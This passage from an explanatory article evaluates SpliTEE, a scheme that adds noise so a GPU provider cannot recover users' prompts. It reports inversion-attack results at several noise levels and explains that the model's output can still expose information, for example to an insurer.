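
| What the GPU sees | Similarity in meaning to the real prompt |
|---|---|
| No noise | 82% |
| μ = 2,500 | 78% |
| μ = 1,000 | 7% |
| μ = 1 | 5% |

At μ = 1, the attack recovered fewer of the right tokens than an unrelated prompt would contain by chance. It still failed with a thousandth of that noise, so the margin of safety against this method is large. If a client sent the same prompt repeatedly, the provider could average out some of the noise, but the provider would need a million repetitions to get from μ = 1 to μ = 1,000. An attack that combined all 28 layers might do better, but nobody has tested one. SpliTEE also relies on the GPU to calculate correctly, so it would not detect a dishonest provider changing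 the results.

### What the answer still reveals

SpliTEE's noise is gone by the time the client receives the answer. Apple's and Google's services add no noise to it, and neither does a model on the client's phone. As with encryption, an insurer can read the diagnosis if the client forwards it.

Protected hardware also does not prevent an insurer from entering what it knows about an applicant and reading the prediction. A provider that sees neither the records nor the sender is unlikely to notice and block this. If the hospitals release the model for use at home, the insurer can run it too, and nobody can restrict its access afterwards.
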